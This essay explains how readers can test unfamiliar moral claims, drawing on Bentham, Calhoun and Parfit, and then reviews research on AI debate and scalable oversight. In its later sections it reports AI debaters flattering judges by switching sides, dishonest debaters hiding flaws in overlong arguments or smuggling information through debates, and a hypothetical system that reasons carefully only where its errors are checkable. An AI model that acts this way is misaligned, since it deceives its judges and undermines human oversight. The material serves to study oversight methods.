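Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The corporations, campaigns and governments with the most resources could get the best systems and use them more widely than their rivals. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain power by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. The researchers add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

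The power to decide what models will argue for matters especially for new moral claims. If the leading models all declined to make the case against inheritance, or always made it badly, many readers would never see a good version of it. Learning to give persuasive arguments less weight wouldn't help these readers, because they can do that only with arguments they have read.

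## How a person can test an unfamiliar moral claim

A reader who can't rely on how convincing a moral argument feels might ask an expert instead, but she then has to recognise an expert without being one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studied this problem for people choosing between specialists who disagree, such as jurors hearing rival scientific witnesses. He lists five kinds of evidence they can use: the specialists' arguments, how many other experts agree with each specialist, how people who assess experts rate them, signs of bias, and the specialists' past records.

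Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because some questions that only experts can answer today become easy later. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such questions right shows her skill even to people who don't understand her methods.

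Moral questions seldom become easy in this way, which creates what philosophers call the credentials problem. People who aren't moral experts can't tell whether a supposed expert's advice on a hard case is correct, and those who are experts don't need the advice. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the best moral theory. If so, a person looking for an expert would first have to know which theory is best. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries believe in moral expertise but disagree about what it consists in.

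A person can test the claim instead of the adviser. There are several tests, and they can be checked against moral claims from the past. A good test would have favoured the right claims and counted against the wrong ones when they were new, using only what people could have known at the time.

### Three claims to try the tests on

In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the law had no good reason to punish sex between men, for which England then hanged people. His essay, *Offences Against One's Self*, is the first known argument for such a reform in England, though it stayed unpublished until 1978. Bentham reasoned that the partners are willing, that the act causes them no pain, and that nobody else has anything to fear from it. He then examined the harms other writers had alleged, such as weakening men or shrinking the population, and found little evidence for any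 of them.

On February 6, 1837, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". Teaching American History's *Slavery a Positive Good* reprints much of the speech. Calhoun argued that every wealthy society had lived on the labour of part of its people, that masters looked after old and sick slaves better than European poorhouses looked after paupers, and that slavery spared the South the conflict between labour and capital. The claim was also unfamiliar, because most earlier southern politicians had apologised for slavery, according to the introduction to another edition, *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*.

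The third claim, Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Suppose 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100. Adding 10 billion people at 40, whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody, doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to 75 then seems an improvement, because it raises the average from 70 and removes the inequality. So 20 billion people at 75 seems better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating the two steps leads to a vast population with lives barely worth living. Parfit found this hard to accept, and philosophers still disagree about whether to accept it or reject one of the steps.

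Calling Bentham right and Calhoun wrong requires a standard of moral progress. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) separates the question of what would count as progress from whether events met that standard. If the standard were agreement with today's opinions, every new claim would fail it. Theories of moral progress offer other standards. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process of change. If people changed their norms through learning, for instance by reducing bias or trying out new arrangements, that is a reason to think the result is progress. Philip Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) treats progress as solving the problems of living together, and asks what everyone affected would agree to in a well-informed conversation. According to Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Michael Huemer thinks that people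 approach moral truths by overcoming biases. These theories disagree about what morality is, but each suggests something a reader can check.

### The premise that carries the weight

A reader can miss the weakest point in a long argument. She can guard against this by finding the premise the conclusion depends on most, writing it down in her own words, and judging it separately from the rest of the argument.

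In Calhoun's speech, the premise about wealthy societies supports his conclusion less than it seems to. If true, it would show that some exploitation is hard to avoid, which doesn't make slavery good. The argument depends far more on a premise he hardly defends, that differences between Black and white people, including supposed intellectual ones, made it right for one group to own the other. A reader who writes that premise out alone can see that nothing supports it. But many white Americans in 1837, including some opponents of slavery, already believed it and would have accepted it without objection.

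Bentham's main premise is that the law shouldn't punish what willing partners do without harming anyone. Many of his contemporaries would have rejected it because they thought God had forbidden the act. The test would therefore have misled these readers about Bentham as well as Calhoun, because people are influenced by the opinions of their time even when they judge a premise alone.

The test reveals a fault in Bentham's essay. Much of his evidence from Greece and Rome concerns boys, and he does not ask whether they could freely consent. The case for leaving adults alone doesn't need that evidence, but a reader who accepted the whole essay would have overlooked the question of the boys' consent, as Bentham did.

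Another limitation is that steps can each look acceptable alone but together lead to a conclusion that seems wrong, as Parfit's do. A reader may then make the Moorean response, which is to reject one of the steps because of that conclusion.

A system trained to persuade could divide its argument into twenty small premises, so that none seemed to matter much, or word the main premise so that denying it would seem heartless. Restating that premise in unemotional language removes some of the wording's persuasive effect.

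### The same principle in other cases

Bentham often asked what else a principle would justify. If concern for the population were a reason to burn men who had sex with men, he wrote, "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire", since monks were supposed to have no children. If disgust were a sufficient reason, a Protestant could not condemn the Spanish for burning Moors or the Portuguese for burning Jews. English readers in 1785 were confident that those burnings were wrong, so the comparison could have persuaded them even if they shared none of Bentham's philosophy.

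The same question is awkward for Calhoun. If better care in old age makes slavery good for the people enslaved, then it would be good to enslave Europe's white paupers too. Hardly any senator would have agreed. But Calhoun could have answered that race made the difference, and that answer would have been logically consistent.

Huemer makes a related point about moral reasoning in general, which Hopster illustrates with a tribe whose members believe they should respect one another's interests. They will extend this respect to outsiders only if they also see that belonging to the tribe makes no moral difference, and consistency alone won't show them this. Comparing cases at least forces the defender of a principle to say which difference is supposed to matter. It would have forced Calhoun to defend his view of race directly instead of talking about poorhouses.

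Some confident judgments count against the repugnant conclusion, and others support it. Few people would swap eighty excellent years for a million years of faint contentment, which suggests that quantity can't always make up for quality. But most people are also sure that a couple doesn't make the world worse by having a child whose life will be good but below average.

A persuasive system can offer only the analogies that favour its conclusion. A reader can guard against this by thinking of her own cases before she reads the system's. Unlike the reversed-stance test, which checks whether an adviser is flattering the user, comparing cases can expose a bad principle even when the adviser is sincere.

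### Who gains

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who understood nothing about cancer could still use that difference to help judge how much to trust a report.

She could have used the same kind of evidence in 1837. Calhoun told the Senate that the "honor and interests" of the people he represented were at stake. According to the introduction to another edition of the speech, *Speech on Reception of Abolition Petitions*, the number of people enslaved in America grew from 700,000 in 1790 to over two million in 1830. Slavery had become more profitable, and a theory that it was good for everyone appeared when slaveholders had more to lose. Bentham, by contrast, had no obvious stake in his conclusion,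 and his notes show he was anxious about expressing it.

Asking whether someone would gain from a moral claim is a weak test when used alone. Enslaved people stood to gain more from abolition than anyone, and that was no reason to doubt their arguments for it. It also matters whether the person making the argument would gain by imposing a burden on others, as slaveholders did, or by escaping one. The test doesn't help with the repugnant conclusion, because nobody living gains much from it.

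A language model's moral claims may be biased even though it has no property to protect and often looks impartial. Its training may have favoured whatever raters liked, and its developer may profit when users come back. Readers can't see either influence in the text. A model can also argue against its developer's commercial interests without losing anything, so doing this is only weak evidence that it is independent.

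### Why people held the old belief

Anyone who says that most people have been wrong about something should explain how that happened. Bentham thought people moved too easily from finding an act physically disgusting to finding it immoral, and that religion and a general suspicion of pleasure made this worse. His example was King James I, who had an Anabaptist burned for his religious opinions. James also hated tobacco, but he couldn't have smokers burned, so he wrote a book against them.

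Bentham also supported his explanation with the order in which England began punishing different acts. If lawmakers had punished acts for the harm they caused, they should have dealt with the most obvious harms first. Yet England made sex between men a capital crime before it punished fraud or the malicious destruction of property with anything more than compensation. One would expect this order if disgust had been the real reason.

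Calhoun also had an explanation for his opponents' beliefs. He said fanatics had taken over the North's pulpits and schools and much of its press, and were teaching the young to hate the South. Explanations that discredit the other side are easy to find, so a reader should also ask whether the same explanation would discredit the new belief. Southern children learned about slavery from pulpits and schools too, so Calhoun's explanation counted at least as much against his own view. Bentham's explanation did not count against him in the same way, because he shared the disgust and called the practice an "abomination" but still argued against punishing it.

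Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, describes three common ways of explaining moral beliefs without assuming they are true: as products of emotion, culture or natural selection. Applied without restraint, these explanations could discredit almost any moral belief, new or old. They are more useful when there is evidence that one side of a dispute depends more on the suspect cause than the other. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose a more specific cause, arguing that people tend to exclude outsiders from moral concern when they see them as a threat, such as a source of violence or disease. The timing of the "positive good" argument for slavery fits this account. The introduction to Calhoun's *Slavery as a Positive Good* links the argument partly to southern whites' terror after Nat Turner's slave rebellion.

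People may dislike the repugnant conclusion because they can't imagine very large numbers, but that would also make it hard to trust anyone's feeling that the huge population is better.

Language models can fluently explain why people hold any given belief. A reader can test such an explanation by asking what would have been different if it were false. Bentham answered that question with his history of punishments.

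### The people affected

Proslavery writers argued at length that enslaved people were content and better off than wage workers in the North. On the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers that a steady stream of people escaped from slavery to the North, but no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. People in 1837 could notice this without a moral theory or hindsight.

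Defenders of slavery also tried to suppress criticism. When abolitionists mailed their literature to southerners in 1835, the postmaster general suggested that postmasters not deliver it, and President Andrew Jackson, himself a slaveholder, agreed, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions*. The next year the House of Representatives adopted a "gag rule" that set aside discussion of abolition. In his speech, Calhoun urged the Senate not to receive petitions against slavery, because debating a right could make people doubt it. An argument that something is good for a group deserves suspicion when the people making it don't want the group or its allies to be heard.

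Testimony can also supply considerations that outsiders would miss. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and became one of its most famous critics, described being lined up at age nine with twenty-eight others and valued like livestock (Current, 2022). He also described how Sophia Auld, who had never owned a slave before, slowly changed from a kind woman into a harsh one. A philosopher comparing the living standards of slaves and paupers would probably not have considered how owning slaves affected people like Auld.

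Anderson uses the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French thinker who opposed slavery, as a warning about relying on philosophers. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he proposed keeping many slaves in bondage for decades to protect the economy and the owners' fortunes. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014), she argues that people are more likely to correct such biases when everyone affected helps design social experiments and interpret their results. She compares these safeguards to double-blind trials in medicine, which make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true.

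The test would have helped Bentham's readers little. Men who had sex with men could not describe their lives in public without risking execution, so nobody could infer anything from their silence. Bentham did consider whether tolerance would harm women by leaving fewer of them with husbands, but he answered for them. Anderson's approach can't settle claims about animals or the people in Parfit's example unless someone represents them, because animals can't testify in words and those people don't exist.

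A persuasive system can easily represent the people a moral claim affects, either by writing a moving account by an imaginary farm worker or by quoting selectively from real ones. Proslavery writers similarly described enslaved people as content while not allowing them to answer. Testimony is worth more when the reader gets it from a source other than the system.

### Time and hostile experts

Judging beliefs by their age would have favoured the wrong side in both historical cases. By 1837, slavery had been accepted for thousands of years, and Huemer notes that Aristotle saw the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Bentham's view had almost no supporters, and hostile experts couldn't criticise his essay because they had never seen it. It appeared in 1978, eleven years after England and Wales legalised sex in private between men over 21.

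Chance also affects which beliefs last. 80,000 Hours asked the historian Christopher Brown whether the abolition of slavery had been likely or a matter of luck. The more abolition depended on luck, the weaker its success is as evidence that abolitionism was right.

A moral claim's survival under criticism is stronger evidence for it when critics have been free to attack it. Goldman points out that someone who can't judge either side's arguments can still notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. He warns against giving much weight to how quickly and smoothly the answers come, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can do that without knowing more. The warning applies even more to chatbots, which can answer nearly any objection in seconds and usually do well even on critical questions designed to expose a weak argument.

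A good record in one field can also mislead. Calhoun warned in 1837 that abolition and the Union could not coexist, and by early 1861 southern states were leaving the Union over slavery. His foresight about disunion did not make him a better judge of whether slavery was good.

Experts have criticized the repugnant conclusion for about four decades and proposed many ways to avoid it, but none has won general agreement. This is good evidence that the argument for it contains no simple mistake, but much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true.

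### Independent routes to the same conclusion

If two people reach a conclusion separately, their agreement is better evidence than one person's opinion. Goldman uses probability theory to show when the second opinion counts. Suppose X and Y both accept a claim. The strength of this evidence is the product of two ratios:

[P(X accepts | true) / P(X accepts | false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)]

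If Y is a devoted follower who believes whatever X does, the ratio for Y is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not X is right. Suppose X's acceptance has a ratio of 3, which moves a reader from 5 to about 14 percent, as before. Her estimate should stay there however many such followers agree. If Y would catch some of X's mistakes, agreeing 80 percent of the time when the claim is true and 40 percent when it is false, the combined ratio is 6 and she should move to 24 percent. Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing, though he agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea.

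Huemer's theory of progress relies on agreement of this kind. Over the centuries, many societies have turned against slavery, torture, dictatorship and the exclusion of women from politics. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Huemer argues that these changes fit one coherent outlook, based on the equality and dignity of persons, and are best explained by societies recognising the same moral truths. Hopster replies that the changes influenced one another, and that technology, economic change and the need to cooperate in a globalising world also pushed societies in the same direction. On his account, the societies are more like Goldman's followers than separate witnesses. His objection makes the spread of these values weaker evidence for them, though it doesn't show that the values are wrong.

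Bentham's claim gained some independent support within a few years, when revolutionary France left sex between men out of its 1791 criminal code. Its legislators had not seen his manuscript, but the support was not fully independent, because European reformers read many of the same books. Bentham quoted Montesquieu and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria. Calhoun's allies could point to defences of slavery based on scripture, economics and race, but most came from people with the same interest in keeping it. By 1837, Britain had legislated to end slavery in most of its empire, even though its planters had also made fortunes from it.

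The repugnant conclusion follows directly from the view that the best outcome has the largest total of well-being. Parfit's argument doesn't assume that view, so it is a partly independent argument for the same conclusion. Both still depend on allowing more people to make up for a lower quality of life.

A chatbot can write a utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious argument for the same conclusion within a minute. All three come from one search for support, so they are less independent than they look. A reader can ask for the same three kinds of argument for the opposite conclusion. If those are equally good, the agreement among the original three is very weak evidence for their conclusion.

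### The argument about wills

Suppose a chatbot gives the argument against inheritance to a well-off mother with grown children. Put plainly, its premise about kinship means that it is wrong to spend money on a relative's comfort if the money could save a stranger. That would make birthday presents and piano lessons wrong, and she is confident they are permissible. But she is equally confident that a man would be wrong to let a stranger's child drown to keep his daughter's new shoes dry. She has to decide whether a will is more like the birthday present or the drowning case. A will differs from a birthday present in one way that favours the argument, because she won't be there to enjoy giving the money.

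Sick strangers and charities would gain from the conclusion, and her own family would lose, so her interests are, if anything, a reason to distrust her reluctance. One of Huemer's examples is another reason to distrust it. Natural selection would have favoured people who felt strong duties to their own children and none to strangers, whether or not that was the correct morality. Natural selection therefore explains her attachment to the custom better than it explains the view that a stranger's life matters, though her culture may explain that view.

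She hasn't yet heard from anyone affected. She could talk to parents who gave their wealth away, to their grown children, and to people who live where treatment is scarce. They might tell her things that are missing from the chatbot's argument and could change the answer, such as a disabled son who had been relying on the money, or a district that has plenty of medicine but no nurses.

The central idea in the chatbot's text is old. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that well-off people ought to give up small comforts to save strangers' lives. Critics have not refuted his argument in the half century since, but most people still don't accept it. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie reached a similar conclusion about large fortunes in 1889, partly because he thought inherited wealth often harms the heirs. Islamic law, by contrast, reserves most of an estate for relatives.

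The argument has done better than Calhoun's would have, but its main premise is still doubtful as a general claim. Suppose she ends up 20 percent confident that the conclusion is true.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

A confidence of 20 percent is too low for belief, but it may be high enough to affect a decision. Suppose leaving the money to her children would cause a moral loss of 10 if the claim is true, and giving it all away would cause a loss of 4 if the claim is false. Ignoring the claim then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Giving everything away immediately has an expected loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

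She could also put off any permanent decision, look into the matter and decide in five years. If her later judgment has an 80 percent chance of being right, whichever answer is true, the expected loss is

0.2 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) = 1.04

Waiting is the best of the three choices if her later judgment has at least about a 62 percent chance of being right. Below that, she would do better to ignore the claim. The figures are invented, and people who disagree about ethics will also disagree about the sizes of the losses. The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm. That is nearly true for a will, since the money moves only when she dies, but it would be false if she were deciding whether to pay for someone's treatment this week.

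If a claim passes only some of the tests, it makes sense to act on it in reversible steps, which limit the damage of a mistake and can produce evidence. She could leave a tenth of her estate to a health charity, tell her children why, and see whether they raise an objection she had overlooked. She could fund a clinic for a year and see what it achieves. These are small versions of the "experiments in living" that Anderson recommends. If an argument calls for a large, permanent step before anyone has had time to examine it, that haste is a reason for caution.

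Someone unsure of the arguments can still distinguish the historical cases by asking which mistakes could be undone. A legislator in 1785 who thought Bentham had a one-in-five chance of being right had a strong reason to stop the hangings, because Parliament could restore the law later but could not bring back anyone it had hanged. Someone who gave Calhoun the same chance in 1837 had no comparable reason to keep people enslaved, since nobody could give them back the years they lost.

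Condorcet's plan for gradual emancipation shows how caution can do harm. Gradual emancipation took decades from the people who remained enslaved, though it seemed careful to people worried about the economy. Before choosing a reversible step, a person should ask who the delay would harm and whether they could recover what they lose.

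## Using AI systems to check moral arguments

Testing a moral claim takes time and often requires knowledge that the reader lacks. AI systems could help, since a system that can write a persuasive case against inheritance can probably also look for flaws in one. But the reader then has to trust the checker, which may have been trained on the same kind of approval as the system that wrote the argument. Researchers have suggested making systems debate each other, having each generation of systems grade the next, and choosing systems by their record on questions with known answers. These methods are easiest to justify for questions whose answers someone can eventually check, and few moral questions are of that kind.

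### How debate is supposed to expose a bad argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

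A debate can shrink a claim that is too large for the judge to check. Suppose one system says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one count must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong one and asks for separate counts for the two halves of that smaller range. After about 20 rounds, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

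In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by hearing a debate, if both debaters play perfectly. These problems, such as working out who wins a board game with a turn limit, need a manageable amount of memory but may take an enormous number of steps. With just one debater, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

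A debate about wills could start in the same way. One system cites a charity's inflated figures, the other disputes them, and the judge looks them up. But the debaters may still disagree about whether kinship can make a small gain in a relative's comfort outweigh a stranger's life. Breaking that question into parts doesn't produce anything the judge can look up, so the judge has to rely on opinion.

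Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone might trust debate to distinguish a picture of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt it for complex moral questions, because people may hold on to mistaken moral feelings. They also worried that a debate follows a single line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several. For example, an error in the charity's figures defeats the argument about wills only if it is large enough to change the overall judgment.

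They suggested choosing questions on which people's unaided answers are biased, and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, for example, philosophers chose a gamble far more often when its description counted deaths instead of lives saved, so the wording influenced some of them, whichever choice was right. If reading a debate first narrowed that difference, the debate would have reduced the wording's influence, though everyone might then agree on the wrong choice.

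### Debates on questions with known answers

Early tests of debate between language models used questions whose answers the researchers could check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer.

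| Judges | Correct with no help | Correct with one adviser | Correct after a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The AI judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. If the same held in ethics, competition between debaters could make their persuasive skill useful to the listener. But these debaters could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine, whereas a debater arguing about kinship has no such text to quote.

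*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without the hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people without expertise judged the debates. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Overall accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, while listening to a single adviser produced no reliable change (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and it ended only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

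Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started far above the human judges, so they had less room to improve. Still, the results give little support for replacing human judges with AI ones, which developers would want to do because human time is expensive.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can influence a judge even when the verdict is correct, because they can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater can convey a little information about an unrelated matter in each round and still be likely to win. The total amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debate about wills could therefore reach the right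 verdict while a debater's choice of examples steered the judge towards a particular charity.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The debate about primes works only if the opponent knows which half of the count is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found in experiments that dishonest human debaters could often avoid exposure by making an argument so long that neither side could find its flaw. They constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

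To build such an argument, a dishonest debater picks claims that support the false answer. Each claim should probably be true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough of these claims, the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater doesn't know where. If one of 100 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random will miss it 90 percent of the time. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of that length.

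Barnes and Christiano found remedies for simpler tricks, but not for the long arguments. If a debater uses a word in two senses, the opponent can question a copy of that debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no access to what was said later. In a debate about wills, the opponent could ask the copy whether "wrong" meant forbidden or merely less than ideal.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in its main theorem. In their version of debate, one system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can give low probabilities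 without finding the flaw, and will win if the prover can't show that any of them is wrong.

The drawback is that some sound arguments also lose. A conclusion that requires ten independent claims to be true is 60 percent likely if each claim is 95 percent likely, but only 35 percent likely if each is 90 percent likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument unstable if small changes like these can have a large effect on its conclusion, and their guarantee of success covers only an honest prover who can find a stable argument. That requirement is sensible in ethics, where nobody can say whether a premise about kinship is 90 or 95 percent likely.

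But their theorem can't show that the premise is true. In the mathematics, people answer the simplest questions, and the debate extends those answers to harder ones. If people are wrong about kinship, even a debate that works perfectly will extend their mistake.

### Debates about moral questions

Henselmans and colleagues questioned models about their own arguments instead of having them debate. They observe that researchers need known answers to check whether debate leads to the truth. Studies of moral debate have therefore mostly examined how debaters and judges behave.

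Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models for their own views, several times and in different words, and dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent. Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose described character conflicted with the model's view. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but seldom switched when given no description of the judge.

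Competition between debaters doesn't remove the incentive to flatter the judge. In Irving and colleagues' original debate game, both systems may give the same answer. For example, if both predict that the judge will favour inheritance and both defend it, the judge hears no case against it. Assigning opposite sides solves this problem, but then one system may have to argue for a position it would otherwise reject.

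Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, with instructions to be objective. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped. On average, the side it chose more often on a question won 84.5 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent if it had chosen at random. One side may have had better arguments, but the researchers suspect that the judge's existing opinions substantially influenced its verdicts. Asking for its verdict before each debate would have helped to separate these explanations. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second, although speaking second is not evidence of a better argument.

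In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models debate without a judge. The models discussed who was at fault in 1,000 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole until they agreed or had completed four rounds. The researchers chose the posts that Reddit commenters disagreed about most.

When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, they initially agreed on 66 percent of the disputes. Over the later rounds, GPT changed its first verdict in only 3.1 percent of all disputes, and Claude in 28.2 percent. But when the models took turns and Claude went first, GPT agreed immediately nearly 90 percent of the time. When GPT went first, immediate agreement fell to about 40 percent. These models are old, and newer ones that reason before answering may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that the order of speaking can determine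 a moral consensus, even when every participant gives reasons for its verdict.

Researchers can also judge arguments against a chosen set of moral principles, which stands in for the missing answer key. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which an adjudicator scores each argument's ethical quality from 0 to 1 by the standards of an ethical system selected in advance. This can catch a debater who applies a principle inconsistently. But selecting the principles already settles much of the dispute, since the argument about wills could score well under principles that count everyone equally and badly under principles centred on family duties.

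### Systems that grade their successors

Adelstein proposes a ladder of evaluators. Philosophers first grade AI systems on philosophical skill, and developers modify the systems to earn better grades. If people can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, this should produce systems slightly better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

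The selection model used earlier shows how a small bias could grow along the way. In that model, s measures how strongly features unrelated to soundness sway a judge. Compared with a judge whom nothing irrelevant sways, choosing the best-scored argument yields only 1/√(1 + s²) times the gain in soundness, while the judge's own scores rise √(1 + s²) times as much. Suppose the philosophers are nearly perfect graders, with an s of 0.1. The arguments they choose are still slightly more persuasive than their soundness warrants. A system that learns from those choices what good philosophy looks like may treat the persuasive features as signs of quality. Suppose this makes s grow by half in each round:

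s in round n = 0.1 × 1.5^(n − 1)

| Round | s | Gain in soundness | Gain in the graders' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 3.84 | 0.25 | 3.97 |

A gain of 1 is what an unswayed grader would achieve in one round. By the tenth round, the scores are rising about four times as fast as at the start, so someone who saw only the scores would think the plan was speeding up. But soundness is rising only a quarter as fast as at the start. It has risen by 7.4, compared with 10 under an unswayed grader, and the total gain will never reach 8 however many rounds follow.

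The growth rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that gains add up from round to round and that the persuasive features are unrelated to soundness. If s stayed at 0.1, the loss would be about half a percent per round and would hardly matter. If each generation corrected for some of its graders' bias, s would shrink. The ladder's success therefore depends on whether systems correct for their graders' biases or copy them, which nobody has measured for moral arguments.

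In his conversation with Adelstein for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. Experiments outside ethics give this doubt some support. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) studied oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. The games had winners, so the researchers could count how often oversight succeeded. For the same gap in skill between the overseer and the overseen system, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

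Developers of a ladder for ethics could make a partial substitute by having people test the new graders in every round on arguments with planted errors, some in polished prose and some in plain prose. If the graders began to miss more of the errors in the polished arguments, s would be growing. The test would work only for errors people know how to plant, so it would become less informative as the systems moved further beyond human philosophers.

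### Choosing a system by its record elsewhere

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a plan that relies less on anyone's taste in philosophy. As Adelstein describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules of reasoning. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or to simplicity versus fit with the data. Developers would test all the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask whichever did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

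The plan assumes that rules which work well on checkable questions also work well in ethics. This is plausible for some rules, such as those against overconfidence, carelessness with numbers and a preference for convenient conclusions, since these faults lead to bad forecasts as well as bad moral arguments. Adelstein does not expect superintelligent systems to share the human tendency to neglect the scale of a problem. A system without this tendency should be better at comparing one family's comfort with several strangers' lives.

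He concedes that ethics might also require the right starting intuitions, and a forecasting test can't select for those. Two systems could reason identically except that one gives a stranger's interests full weight and the other gives them a tenth of that. They would predict eclipses and elections equally well but give different answers to moral questions about wills.

Adelstein answers that if even this plan failed, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that AI systems had found the right answers. A commenter at Forethought agreed that nobody would be sure of this, but questioned whether the plan brings us as close as we can get. Adelstein's answer is a reason to try the plan if nothing better is available, but it doesn't make the assumption about ethics more likely to be true.

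A system may also recognise which questions have checkable answers. It could reason carefully when developers will discover its mistakes, as with forecasts, but write whatever pleases readers about ethics. Its forecasting record would then be poor evidence of how it reaches moral conclusions. Developers could test for this by asking moral questions that depend on facts they know but the system must work out, such as whether a policy harmed the people it was meant to help.

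Even correct answers might not persuade anyone. A commenter on Adelstein's essay predicted that a superintelligent system would deny moral realism and that philosophers such as Adelstein would still refuse to accept it.

### What agreement between systems is worth

Adelstein also suggests training several different models and trusting them where they agree, because systems that track the truth should reach the same conclusions. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more mistakes they share.

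Suppose each system is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no moral questions, and a reader is 5 percent confident in the conclusion about wills before several systems tell her it is true. The table shows her new confidence in two cases. In the first, the systems reason independently. In the second, they all follow a common source, such as the same widely read essays, on half of all questions, and that source is also right 70 percent of the time.

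| Number of systems, all agreeing | Confidence if independent | Confidence if they share a source on half of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 11% |

When AI systems share a source, agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Ten systems that were each right 70 percent of the time would rarely all agree if they reasoned separately. If they do all agree, they most likely followed the shared source, and their answers are in effect one opinion.

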